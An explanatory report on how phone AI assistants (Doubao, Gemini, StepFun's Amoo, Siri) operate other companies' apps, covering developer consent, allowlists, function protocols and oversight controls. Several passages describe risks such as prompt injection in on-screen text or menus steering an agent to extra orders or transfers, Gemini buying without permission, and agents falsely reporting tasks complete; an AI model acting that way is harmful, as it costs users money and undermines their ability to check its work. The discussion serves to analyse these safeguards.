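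The pause also applied to the M153, whose assistant would no longer order a taxi or a meal or carry out tasks across devices. Several owners told 闫 that they had become so used to handing over these jobs that doing them by hand now felt strange. The assistant could still set alarms, make calls, search files and answer questions about what was on the screen, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. It could also still operate ByteDance's Douyin and its office app Feishu, so the pause hurt ByteDance less than it hurt its competitors.

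闫 writes that 90% of the popular apps had by then come to support the agent, but the article is sympathetic to ByteDance and gives no source for the figure. "Support" probably means that the agent could operate these apps because nobody was stopping it. It can hardly mean consent, given how many popular apps refused the agent a month later.

### Whose consent does silence stand for?

During the 30 days, the agent could not operate an app without the developer's agreement, even if the user had consented. M153 owners, who had bought the phone for this feature and authorised the agent to use their accounts, lost it even in apps whose developers had never complained. The default protected developers who hadn't yet heard of SAEP or decided whether to agree.

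The later default puts the burden on those same developers. A company that says nothing may be content, or it may be undecided or unaware that the protocol exists. Tencent and Alibaba have staff to follow such announcements, but a two-person team with a recipe app probably doesn't. Mango TV, a video service, was not on the refusal list in mid-October but had refused by October 22, so its earlier silence was not a reliable sign of consent.

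Supporters compare SAEP with robots.txt, the file in which a website tells search engines what they may not collect. Search engines treat a site without such a file as open, and this default worked well enough for the web. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the state broadcaster CCTV that a standard declaration lowers the cost of negotiating over the millions of phone apps (央视新闻, *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？*, 2026). The comparison has limits, because a search engine mostly copies public pages, whereas the agent works inside a logged-in account and can send messages or spend money there. And if every phone maker publishes its own protocol, a developer who wants no agents will have to find and respond to each one.

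After October 14, a developer's silence means only that it has not objected, and the user is the only one who consents. The user's consent may be enough for a taxi app, but it is less convincing for a group chat, where the agent also reads messages from people who have not agreed to anything. Sacks raises the question of these bystanders, but under SAEP they have no say of their own. Only the messaging app's developer could object on their behalf.

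ByteDance could have kept the stricter default, under which an agent operates only the apps on an allowlist, as Google does with Gemini. Judging by the 30 days, that would have mostly confined the assistant to ByteDance's own products.

### Who refused and who did not

On October 14, ByteDance published a list of apps that had refused its Doubao phone assistant, and added to it during the day. The list had 151 apps late in the morning (李, 2026, *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*), 153 in the afternoon (罗) and 155 by the evening (中国宁波网, 2026, *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机*).

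| Company and affiliates | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the map app Amap, the AI app Qwen |
| Kuaishou | 14 | The short-video app Kuaishou, Kling AI |
| Meituan | 11 | The food delivery and local services app Meituan |
| Ezviz | 7 | Apps from a maker of home security devices |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, rednote, Xiaomi's Mi Home, several banks, the three big telecom operators |

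Tencent and Alibaba apps make up 57% of the list. 罗 noticed that ByteDance marked both groups "including but not limited to", so the actual number of their apps may be higher.

The apps that are off-limits to the assistant still run on both phones, and users can operate them by hand. The assistant isn't allowed to read their screens or tap in them, so a task that needs one of them stops there until the user does that part. This severely limits the assistant's use for everyday errands. For instance, the curry order from the first section would fail in Meituan and in Ele.me, Alibaba's delivery app.

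By mid-October, JD.com had not refused to let Doubao operate any of its apps, according to 极客公园. The video services iQiyi and Bilibili were also missing from the list of refusals, as were the apps drivers use to control cars from BYD, Nio, Xpeng and Li Auto. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Merchants Bank had refused, but most of the other large state-owned banks had not.

A week later the list had 166 apps. 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) lists 22 additions, including Air China, the classifieds site 58.com, the fitness app Keep and the document scanner CamScanner. These seem to be additions to the first version, which had 151 apps, because the 22 include the ride-hailing app Didi and Tencent's WorkBuddy, which were already on the list by the evening of October 14 or soon after. The total rose by fewer than 22 because ByteDance stopped listing finance apps one by one.

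ByteDance also now restricts the assistant in banking, payments, credit and similar services, whether or not the developer has declared anything. A bank's failure to respond to ByteDance therefore no longer counts as permission.

### The Honor of Kings logouts

On the evening of September 24, NaviX Ultra owners who logged in to Honor of Kings, a competitive mobile game from Tencent, received a warning about their device environment, and the game logged them out. It also briefly suspended some accounts for using third-party assistance tools, according to 极客公园.

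ByteDance apologised the next day. It said that the assistant had not done anything in the game and that the company was talking to Tencent but had received no clear response. It also advised owners not to keep trying to log in. Tencent's explanation consists mainly of its general rules, which ban unauthorised third-party software, plug-ins and systems from its games (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*). In mid-October Yicai Global still described the cause as unconfirmed.

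Some evidence supports ByteDance's account. Under the company's 30-day rule, the assistant should not have been operating the game in September. Journalists who later ran the game with screen automation switched off still set off its security checks, so the trigger was probably something about the phone itself, perhaps the assistant's system permissions, rather than the agent's taps.

If that is right, SAEP can't solve the problem. Tencent can use it to keep the agent out of Honor of Kings, but the game may still block the phone when its owner wants to play by hand.

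### Why app makers object

ByteDance's list doesn't include reasons, and 符 notes that Tencent and Alibaba didn't explain their refusals. Most of the explanations come from journalists and outside experts, so it is hard to know how much each reason mattered to a particular company.

Security is the most common reason given for blocking the agent. Social apps hold private conversations, shops must guard against fraudulent orders and refunds, and banks have strict rules on identity. Sacks reports that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the user's, which makes fraud harder to detect. Bank systems look for simulated taps because criminals use them too. In games, simulated taps are a sign of cheating, and Zheng complained to CCTV that platforms often group user-authorised agents with malicious cheating tools.

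Nobody has settled whether the user, the app's maker or ByteDance should bear the loss if an agent sends money to the wrong person. Singapore Management University reported similar concerns from its computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, who was surprised that ZTE had granted such deep access without the developers' consent.

He also expects agents to hurt apps' advertising revenue because people will spend less time in them. A shopper who asks the assistant for the cheapest kettle never scrolls past the sponsored ones. 极客公园 sees this in the pattern of refusals: companies that depend on traffic to their own home pages tended to refuse, and those that mainly want orders tended to wait. JD.com fits the second group reasonably well. Didi fits it badly, since it earns its money from rides but still refused. Advertising also doesn't explain why Ezviz and Mi Home refused. Their apps control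 cameras and other devices in people's homes, so the obvious worry is security.

Competition seems to matter too. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen are rivals of Doubao, and Tencent is building its own way for AI agents to use services. In June 2026 WeChat began letting developers of mini-programs authorise an AI to use their services, and Meituan and Didi were among the first to test it, according to 符. Both refused Doubao, but they evidently don't object to an agent when they can decide what it may call.

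ByteDance's defenders reply that the user has authorised the agent, and several law scholars quoted by 闫 argue that the platform's permission should not also be necessary. This is a good answer to a shop that mainly wants people to keep looking at advertisements. A bank has a more practical problem, because its server receives only a transfer from a customer's phone and can't check what the customer authorised. The phone has information that the bank lacks, since SAEP's log is meant to record when the agent acts. If the phone reliably labelled the agent's actions for the app, the bank could require an extra check on the agent's transfers but not on those the customer makes directly.

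## Google's Gemini task automation on Android

Google has been more cautious than ByteDance about which apps its assistant may operate. Gemini can operate an app through its screen only if the app is on an allowlist that Google sends to the phone. The feature, which Google calls both task automation and screen automation, is still in beta. It started in March 2026 with six apps, mostly for food and rides, and by mid-November the list had 114. Gemini prepares an order or a booking and normally stops before the last step so the user makes the payment.

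### How a session works

Gemini's automation runs on Computer Control, Android's framework for preinstalled assistants. Suppose that a user asks for the vegetable curry again.

Gemini needs a permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL to automate tasks. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), an analysis of code in a test version, explains that an app can hold this permission only if the operating system lists the app's digital certificate. An unknown developer's app therefore can't get the permission just by persuading the user to grant it. The rule also blocks rival assistants that the user might prefer, and it doesn't prevent mistakes by the preinstalled assistant.

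Gemini then requests a session for the apps it needs to operate. According to Google, a session can cover up to six apps, which Gemini uses one after another, and Android allows only one active session at a time. Ordering the curry requires only one app. If Gemini does something other than place the order, it shouldn't be able to open the user's email, because the session request didn't include the email app.

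A setting in Android's code determines how strictly the system limits Gemini to the requested apps. Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, describes three versions. The strict one allows only the requested apps. The relaxed one also allows any app that the user can't start from the home screen, and the loosest allows everything except the component that handles permissions. Even the loosest should therefore keep an agent from approving its own requests for more access. All three apply to whole apps, so none stops Gemini from opening the saved addresses in an app where it only needs the menu.

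When Gemini requests a session, Android displays a permission dialog that the assistant can't skip or reword. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports draft text from a test version, informing the user that the assistant can see and operate other apps "even when the apps are in the background". The user approves access to an app, so the same approval covers looking up the price of a ride and booking it.

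If the user agrees, Android starts the delivery app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, so the user can keep using the phone. An earlier Google prototype worked on the phone's real screen, where a call, alarm or notification could interrupt it, as Android Authority points out. Message notifications disrupted agents the most in the AndroidReality tests, so a separate display should help.

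Google also says that Gemini can't reach the rest of the device from this virtual window, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. The operating system keeps control of the window, and e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, a copy of a change to Android's source code, gives the assistant only a limited set of operations that the developers considered safe. But the delivery app in that window is still logged in to the user's account, so if Gemini places an order by mistake, the restaurant will still receive it.

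Gemini now goes through the usual loop of screenshots and actions. According to Google's description, Android passes Gemini's taps, swipes and text to the app without checking whether they fit the request. Android would also pass them on if Gemini had picked the wrong curry or was following a prompt injection, which is text on the screen that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

The last step is the handover, in which Gemini can give control of the app to the user, who can also take control at any time. Google suggests handovers for confirming transactions, but Gemini decides when one is due. Google's description doesn't mention Android itself recognising a checkout page or blocking a tap on "Place order". The stop before payment therefore depends on Gemini's training or instructions, and it could fail. Google's help page for users, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select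 Android apps*, lists buying something without the user's permission among Gemini's possible mistakes.

### An order on Zomato, and other tests

In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) describes asking Gemini on a Galaxy S26 Ultra to order food from a nearby restaurant on Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini opened the app and got past a screen for switching dark mode on or off. It searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the right portion size and added it to the basket with a free dessert. Then it stopped and asked Siddiqui to pay.

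The dark-mode screen had nothing to do with the order. Similar surprises disrupted many of the agents in AndroidReality, so Gemini did well to recover. The dessert is harder to judge, because Siddiqui was pleased with it but doesn't mention having asked for it. If Gemini had accepted a paid extra in the same way, the user would have had to spot it at checkout.

Other journalists have had similar results. In March, 9to5Google's *Gemini can now order your lunch as Android app control rolls out* described a request for a spicy chicken sandwich from Popeyes on Uber Eats. Gemini filled the basket, skipped the add-on pages, and called the user back at checkout with a notification and a strong vibration. Tom's Guide's *I just asked Gemini on the Galaxy S26 to order Dunkin' Donuts* reported that Gemini correctly ordered a coffee and a donut, which arrived 24 minutes later.

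*Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) describes using Gemini in three apps in November. In Uber, Gemini compared the available rides to the airport, listed their prices and reported that they included no surge charge. It also put groceries in a basket on Blinkit and repeated an old coffee order on Zomato, though these errands took some back-and-forth. Singh had to approve Gemini's access to each app separately.

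Singh found task automation less frustrating than using other companies' apps through Gemini's connectors, which work with an app directly in the background. This is a little surprising, since a direct connection should be more reliable. The connectors Singh tried may have offered too few functions.

None of the four journalists reports a wrong order, but four people's errands are too few to establish a success rate. The errands were also easy, with a known shop or dish and few conditions. At launch the feature ran on Gemini 3, according to SamMobile (2026), and both Gemini 3 models in AndroidDaily did worse when a task set more conditions. Ordering a vegetarian dinner for four, under a certain price and delivered by seven, would be a harder test than any of the published ones.

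### What the user can watch and stop

Users can always allow screen automation, have Gemini ask every time, or not allow it. "Ask every time" was the default in the test version that 9to5Google examined. Some users may not see this setting. Singh couldn't find it in Gemini on the Pixel 10 and could only turn the feature on by making a request and answering the pop-up.

Gemini may show the user a plan before it starts, and the user can correct it. Once the task is running, a notification lets the user view its progress or stop it. The live view shows the app on the virtual display as Gemini taps through it, with a button for taking control. Android Authority explains that this view is a copy on a second display, so the user can resize or touch it without forcing the app to restart. A restart could ruin the agent's work. The test version also contained a warning for users who open the same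 app normally while Gemini is using it, saying that stopping the task might lose its progress.

Gemini's response to a risky step depends on what the step is, as Google describes it:

| Gemini may hand over control for | Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before |
|---|---|
| Entering passwords or payment details | Sending a message, for example to a driver |
| Finalising a transaction | Changing details such as the delivery address |
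| Signing in or creating an account | |

As with Doubao, users see the app's own page when the assistant hands over control, but they have to rely on the assistant's description of the step when it asks for confirmation. Google doesn't promise that Gemini will do either. It writes that Gemini "may pause" and "aims to ask", and that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks.

Google holds the user responsible for everything Gemini does, including mistaken purchases, and calls monitoring the most important protection. This advice is hard to reconcile with how people are meant to use the feature. Gemini works in the background and keeps going after the user closes the chat. The tester at 9to5Google found that ordering through Gemini wasn't really faster than filling the basket by hand, and that the benefit was being free to do something else. A user who watches every tap gives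 up that benefit. Singh watched out of fascination with something new, but few people will keep watching once they order this way routinely.

Most users will probably check only the checkout page, where they can notice a wrong dish, quantity, address or price. That page won't show what Gemini skipped earlier. Skipping the add-on pages didn't matter for the chicken sandwich order, but on another order a skipped page might have included a question about allergies. The checkout page also won't show a message that Gemini has already sent to the driver. Even people who look carefully miss things, as the non-expert judges in the AndroidDaily study did.

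Some tasks involve no checkout and end with Gemini's own report. Singh could have verified Gemini's report that Uber's prices included no surge charge only by looking in Uber. Google's example request "Add milk and eggs to my grocery cart" is another such task. Google warns that Gemini may report a task as complete when it isn't. With groceries this does little harm, because the user has to return to the cart to buy anything. A wrong price matters more if the user acts on it.

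Gemini may soon be able to carry out background tasks while the phone is locked. The code that Android Authority examined in 2025 let an assistant keep the virtual display active after the phone locked, if the user had unlocked the phone to start the session. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (July 2026) reported new text about apps that could operate other apps "even if the screen is locked", after the user had paired the controlling apps with the device using a PIN. Google may never release this feature. If it does, nobody will be watching the live view while the phone is locked, so oversight will depend on Gemini recognising when to call the user back.

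The controls can also fail. In one of 9to5Google's March tests, the live view filled the screen and wouldn't close, and the tester had to force the phone to restart. This was a single fault in the first days of a beta, but it occurred in the screen that is supposed to let the user step in.

### Screenshots and human reviewers

Gemini processes the virtual display in the cloud, so images of the user's apps leave the phone. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that the screenshots can include any information visible in the app. If the Keep activity setting is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots, and Google uses the screenshots to improve its services. 9to5Google's *Gemini ‘screen automation’ will place orders, book rides for you on Android* reported the same notice in a test version of the Google app before the launch.

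Google doesn't give a separate storage period for automation screenshots. Its general rules for Gemini presumably apply to them:

| | Keep activity on | Keep activity off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours |
| Training of Google's AI models | Yes | Only if the user sends feedback |
| Human review | To improve services and for safety | For safety, or if the user sends feedback |
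| Storage of material that people have reviewed | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity | Up to three years for reviewed feedback and the chats attached to it |

Google separates the material from the user's account before outside reviewers see it, but this may do little to anonymize a screenshot. A checkout page often shows a name, a street address and part of a card number, which stay in the screenshot unless Google also removes them. The screenshot may also show details of people who never agreed to this, such as the courier or a friend receiving the food.

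Google tells users plainly that people may look at their screens. Users who object can turn Keep activity off, but Gemini then loses its connection to services such as Google Workspace. ByteDance went further by promising not to store Doubao's screen content in the cloud for training, though outsiders can't easily verify either company's commitments. Google also asks users not to use automation for sensitive tasks or type passwords or card details into the chat. A user who needs to enter these details should take control and do it in the app.

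### From six apps to 114

The first six apps were Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. Siddiqui took the first two numbers in the table from information Google had made public and counted the rest on phones.

| Date in 2026 | Apps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | Launch on the Galaxy S26 series, followed by the Pixel 10 series |
| July | More than 40 | Google announces wider support |
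| November 10 | 106 | Google extends the feature to the UK, India and Japan |
| November 12 | 114 | Eight more entries, mostly for Australia and Canada |

Over the summer, Google also brought its Gemini Intelligence features, which include task automation, to the Pixel 11 and Samsung's new folding phones. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, reported that the motorola signature 27 would be the first phone with these features from a manufacturer other than Google or Samsung, with US pre-orders starting November 19. In the three new countries, users must be at least 18.

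The rise from six to 114 apps overstates what any one person has gained. Many entries are regional versions of the same chains, such as McDonald's and KFC. HelenTech's *Gemini、タスク自動化の対象は現時点で 114 アプリ、日本向けは 13 アプリが確認* (2026) counts 13 apps meant for Japan and 30 for users worldwide, so a Japanese user has 43 at most. Gemini can't yet operate some of those, including Microsoft Word and Outlook. The phone also has to support the feature, and Siddiqui found the same list on two that don't, a Pixel 7a and a Pixel 9 Pro XL.

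Each entry on the list contains an app's package name and signing certificate. The package name identifies the app on Android, but anyone could copy it into another app. The certificate is much harder to fake because it lets the phone check that the app was signed with the developer's secret key. A counterfeit Zomato app with the same package name won't match the list, because its maker can't sign it with Zomato's key. According to Siddiqui, only the official Play Store version of an app qualifies.

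This keeps Gemini from typing a user's address into a fake app. It doesn't guarantee that the content in a real app is trustworthy. For example, a restaurant on Zomato could still put misleading text in its menu.

Because the list comes from Google's servers, Google can change it without waiting for a new version of Android. It grew by eight apps in two days in November. Phones running Canary, an early test version of Android, receive 20 more entries that Google is still testing, for a total of 134.

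### Who chooses the apps

In Google's February announcement, McCullough promoted the screen route to developers as a way to reach AI agents "with zero code". In the same announcement, Google limited the preview to "a curated selection of apps", although Gemini could technically try to order from almost any delivery app on the phone.

Google's stated reason is quality. McCullough wrote that the company was working with a small set of developers and concentrating on good user experiences. The uneven results in Tran and colleagues' tests of unfamiliar apps support this caution. Google can test Gemini in Zomato before letting the public use it there. Google probably also wants to avoid a dispute like ByteDance's, because it runs the Play Store and has to stay on reasonable terms with the companies whose apps it distributes.

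Google seems to have asked at least some developers for permission. McCullough (2026), in *Building for the Intelligence System on Android*, called the first food and ride-hailing companies "partners", and SamMobile also wrote of partner apps. But "partner" can mean many things, so the word doesn't show that all 114 developers agreed. Google hasn't published the apps' names, as HelenTech points out, so a developer it hasn't contacted might learn from a journalist that Gemini can operate their app.

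Developers who don't want Gemini to operate their apps have no obvious way to refuse. In its developer guide, Google treats the user's permission as enough and describes no way to refuse like the one ByteDance accepts under SAEP. Google directs developers who want more control to AppFunctions, which means building something for the assistant rather than blocking it.

Developers have one indirect way to stop Gemini from operating their app through the screen, which is to make it available as a Connected App, a service that exchanges data with Gemini directly. Google says that screen automation won't work on these apps. The developer instead decides which functions Gemini can call. This suits a company that wants to take orders through Gemini on its own terms, but it doesn't help one that wants to avoid Gemini altogether.

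The list also excludes companies that might want to be on it. Zomato and Blinkit work with Gemini in India, while their rivals Swiggy and Zepto don't, and Siddiqui found no public explanation of how Google chose. A user who has Swiggy installed and is willing to let Gemini use it can't override the list. For now this affects the owners of a few expensive phones. If ordering through an assistant becomes common, Google's choice of apps could decide which competitor gets an order.

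## StepFun's phone and assistants that need each app's cooperation

StepFun's first phone, the STEPX Neo, went on sale in China on October 13, 2026, the day before ByteDance published its list of refusals. StepFun has plenty of experience with GUI agents, since it trained Step-GUI and employs most of the AndroidDaily researchers. Yet according to *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作* (母, 2026), the phone's assistant, Amoo, mostly works through connections agreed with the makers of over 100 apps, rather than through simulated taps.

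### How a coffee order reaches Alipay

StepFun connects each partner through whichever protocol the partner asks for. This can be MCP, with its list of defined functions, or Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google started that lets one AI agent hand a task to another. In A2A, the receiving agent publishes a list of what it can do, may ask questions while it works, and returns the result.

The payment app Alipay has its own assistant, Abao, so an Alipay order on this phone involves two agents. 爱范儿's *阶跃AI手机STEPX Neo正式发布，接入支付宝阿宝300余项服务* (2026), which reads like company material, gives the example of a user who wants an unsweetened iced Americano and asks for a deal. The order runs roughly like this:

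1. Amoo works out what the user wants and passes the request to Abao.
2. Abao looks for vouchers that suit the user's location and taste.
3. The offers appear in the chat with Amoo, and the user picks one.
4. The user confirms the payment, and Alipay charges the account.
5. The voucher comes back to the same chat, ready for the café to redeem.

The user never opens Alipay. At launch, Amoo could reach more than 300 services this way, including food delivery, parcels, home repairs and government services.

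Alipay described a strict division of duties when it announced the partnership in July, according to 凤凰网's *支付宝“阿宝”与阶跃达成系统级合作* (2026). Amoo interprets the request but has no access to the user's Alipay account or money. Abao carries out the task but can't control the phone or other companies' apps. The user has to confirm payments and authorisations by hand. If the system works as described, it comes much closer to least privilege than a GUI agent does.

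The confirmation matters more, though, because the user doesn't see Alipay's normal checkout page. A message that Alipay generates from the actual order, with the café, the drink and the total, would let the user check the purchase about as well as that page does. A summary written by Amoo could repeat Amoo's own mistake.

Using two models also adds another point at which a request can be misinterpreted. Amoo might omit the word "unsweetened" when it passes on a coffee order, and Abao would then follow the instruction it received and order the wrong coffee. Function calls make such errors less likely because the service can check each input. The travel company Ctrip lets Amoo search for flights, hotels and train tickets with function calls through MCP.

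### The apps missing at launch

Taobao, WeChat and Douyin, three of the most widely used apps in China, were not among the first partners. Part of Taobao was available indirectly, because Abao can place orders with Taobao's instant-delivery service. WeChat joined on December 8. 爱范儿's *STEPX Neo 再迎更新* (2026) reported that Amoo can now send a WeChat message or start a voice or video call once the user authorises and confirms it. Tencent has also connected QQ Music, its reading app WeRead and its work assistant WorkBuddy.

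Like Tencent, Meituan and Didi refused Doubao, but 智东西's *阶跃首款AI智能体手机，来了！* (2026) lists both among the partners StepFun named in July.

WeChat is an example of a partner app that offers assistants limited functions. In June it began offering phone makers an A2A connection, starting with Honor. 黄 (2026) explains in *微信给AI手机留了一道门* that the phone's assistant sends an instruction, and WeChat carries it out and returns the result. 爱范儿 (2026) tried this on an Honor 500 Pro for *微信终于要给 AI 手机开门了*. The assistant could send text messages, start calls, and open WeChat's scanner and payment code. It couldn't send pictures, stickers, or cash gifts (red packets), transfer money, or open public account pages.

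Leaving out transfers is sensible while the connection is new, but it's harder to see a safety reason for leaving out stickers. Ctrip also lets Amoo search for a flight, but the user presumably has to book it in Ctrip's own app. The count of 100 connected apps is therefore a poor measure of how many errands the assistant can finish.

### AppFunctions and Siri

Google and Apple also rely on functions that developers declare, but they differ in what happens when an app has none.

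| Assistant | How it uses other companies' apps | If the app offers no suitable function |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun's Amoo | MCP, A2A and similar connections, agreed with each partner | The user usually has to do it by hand |
| Google's Gemini | AppFunctions and Connected Apps | Gemini can use the screen if the app is on Google's allowlist |
| Apple's Siri | App Intents | The user has to do it by hand |

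InfoQ's *Google Unveils AppFunctions to Connect AI Agents and Android Apps* describes a user who asks Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung Gallery. Gemini calls the gallery's function, receives the photos and shows them in its own window. The photos stay available for the rest of the conversation, so the user can then ask Gemini to edit or share them. The function runs on the phone, which avoids the delay of calling a server.

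This is an easy case, because AppFunctions was then in early beta on the Galaxy S26, and Samsung makes both the phone and the gallery app. It also shows a limit of declared functions, since the gallery's developer decides what Gemini can request but has less control over the photos once Gemini has them.

According to InfoQ, Google requires a confirmation for sensitive actions such as purchases, which is a firmer promise than the "aims to ask" on Google's help page for screen automation. In late October, Google opened a preview of a Connected Apps Platform for developers who want to link their services to Gemini and Search, according to Diaz (2026), in *Google preps more Connected Apps for users*.

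Apple has moved more slowly. In June 2026 it presented Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, as part of iOS 27, the iPhone's operating system. PocketGamer.biz's *Apple unveils AI frameworks and agentic coding tools in Xcode 27* reported that developers could use App Intents to give Siri AI access to their apps' actions and to what was on the screen. But Apple had prepared fixed descriptions, called schemas, for particular kinds of activity. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's forum, the developer zulfishah asked what to do about actions that didn't fit, such as adding a tag to a contact. At an Apple question session that month, another developer asked why the company had chosen hard-coded schemas at all.

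In July, a test version of iOS 27 let Siri AI draw information from a few other companies' apps (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*), starting with a car app (Chawake, 2026, *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps*). A larger change came on November 3, when Apple let any app use App Intents with Siri AI in the test versions of iOS 27.3 (Quintet, 2026, *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes*). Developers can define their own actions and combine several into a "skill". They can only test these internally for now, but Apple will accept them in the App Store from the spring (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*).

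In December 2026, ordinary iPhone users still can't ask Siri to perform most of these custom actions. The preview also has daily usage limits and is restricted in the European Union, and Apple plans to charge for heavier use, according to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026). An AI-written summary of a podcast, TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), mentions a cap of about 40 actions per app. That would be plenty for a delivery app but tight for a photo editor.

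Apple doesn't appear to let Siri operate other companies' apps by tapping through their screens. According to *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026*, in the newsletter codemeetai (2026), the new Siri can reach an app only through App Intents. This is a developer's reading of the rules, not a statement from Apple. Siri is aware of what's on the screen, but that doesn't mean it can press an app's buttons. Other companies can't easily offer a GUI agent that does so, since iOS has long kept one app from sending taps to another.

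### The case for declared functions

The best argument for this approach is that it limits the damage a confused or manipulated assistant can do. Suppose a message tricks the assistant into trying to send the user's money to a stranger. The functions WeChat offered in June don't include transfers, so the attempt would fail, whereas a GUI agent could open the transfer page.

Functions also keep working when an app's layout changes, and a list that moves at the wrong moment, as in AndroidDaily, can't cause a wrong tap. The assistant also doesn't need a stream of screenshots, which drains the battery and causes delay, according to 母.

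When something goes wrong, a function call is easier to trace, as 母 notes. If the café hands over a sweetened coffee, the request that Amoo sent to Abao should show which of them dropped the instruction to leave out sugar. StepFun says that users can audit and undo everything its phone does. A record of each call makes the auditing claim believable, but some actions can't be undone, such as ordering a coffee that the user has already drunk.

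Each function also comes from a company that can be held accountable for it, such as Ctrip for flight search results or Alipay for a payment. When an agent operates an app through the screen, the app's maker can reasonably say that it designed the checkout page for people and never agreed to let a machine use it. It can't say that about a function it published for assistants.

### Slow coverage, omitted functions and wrong calls

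Each company has to agree to all this and then build it. 母 found that StepFun's partnerships were not progressing quickly, because the phone maker has to negotiate with each developer over which functions and data to open. Honor began talking to WeChat in 2025 and got its connection in June 2026, according to 黄. A small phone maker would probably wait longer, and phone makers may never approach the developer of a small app.

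Large intermediaries can speed this up. Alipay says it has adapted over 10,000 services for Abao, which also works with five phone brands and 16 carmakers, so a café already available through Abao doesn't need a separate agreement with StepFun. But this gives Alipay considerable influence over which café the user hears about. StepFun's Step Studio, which lets users create apps by describing them, is another partial solution. It might replace a missing to-do list, but not Taobao.

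Some companies have little reason to join quickly. 母 writes that many platforms fear losing traffic to the assistant and getting only a small fee per call in return. Such a company can join and still withhold its most important functions. An assistant that relies on functions the developer provides can't then perform those actions for the user, even when the button for them is on the screen.

A valid call can still be wrong. If the user has two friends called Li Wei, Amoo can send a perfectly formed message to the wrong one. WeChat can check that the contact exists but not which friend the user meant. Manipulated calls look just as correct, for example if a prompt injection in a restaurant's description makes the assistant order something extra. Least privilege reduces the number of harmful calls the assistant can make, but it doesn't stop an assistant that is allowed to order food from ordering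 the wrong food.

These mistakes may also be harder to notice. *发微信不用再点开了？手机厂商和微信做了这件事* (韦 and 张, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who warned that an A2A assistant may carry out a faulty or malicious instruction without anything appearing in the foreground. The STEPX Neo has a small display on its back that lights up while Amoo works on a long task (爱范儿, *不是水桶机，却想颠覆行业*, 2026). The display shows that Amoo is busy but not whom it is writing to. For messages, a confirmation showing the recipient's full name and the full text would be more useful.

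### Command-line agents, a third route

An agent can also bypass both the screen and the developer's functions. Android has a command-line interface (CLI) that lets a person or program control the phone with typed commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether agents that use only this interface can do the same tasks as GUI agents.

One example is deleting a video from a folder. A GUI agent needed seven steps to open the file manager, find the video and confirm the deletion. A command-line agent needed three steps to list the folder, delete the file and list the folder again.

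For data inside an app, the agents could use Android's shared data stores, send commands to system services, or write directly to the app's own database. Unlike the API route, these methods don't depend on a function that the developer has offered to assistants, so they can work even on apps whose developers don't know about AI agents.

Gu and colleagues tested three coding agents, which normally write software, with four models. The agents sent commands through ADB and received only text, with no screenshots or accessibility tree. The researchers compared them with three GUI agents on 116 tasks from AndroidWorld and 117 from MobileWorld. They ran each test three times, and programs checked the results. The table gives the average success rates and the number of steps per task.

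| Agent and model | Route | AndroidWorld | Steps | MobileWorld | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | CLI | 71.8% | 15.2 | 51.9% | 30.2 |
| mini-swe-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | CLI | 70.7% | 12.1 | 43.6% | 33.5 |
| Terminus-2, GPT-5.3 Codex | CLI | 63.2% | 7.1 | 36.2% | 24.5 |
| Terminus-2, MiniMax M2.7 | CLI | 55.2% | 14.5 | 16.8% | 32.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | 69.3% | 15.5 | 43.2% | 34.7 |
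| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | 68.1% | 18.4 | 26.3% | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | 57.8% | 17.4 | 13.3% | 25.6 |

The command-line agents did well for systems with no training on phones. The table doesn't show that the interface alone was responsible, because the two groups also used different models.

Opus 4.7 was among the strongest models available, while the GUI agents ran on much smaller open models. ByteDance's Seed1.8, working through the screen, reportedly scored 52.1% on MobileWorld, about the same as Claude Code. By October, a GUI agent using a newer model had passed 80%.

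*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it uses the same model throughout. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 74.7% of 335 tasks through the screen alone and 77.0% when it could also use the command line. It reached 79.2% with the paper's system, DroidTool, in which AI agents write and test small programs that read and change an app's data. The average number of steps fell from 8.1 to 6.5. Direct access to data therefore seems to help, but only by a few points.

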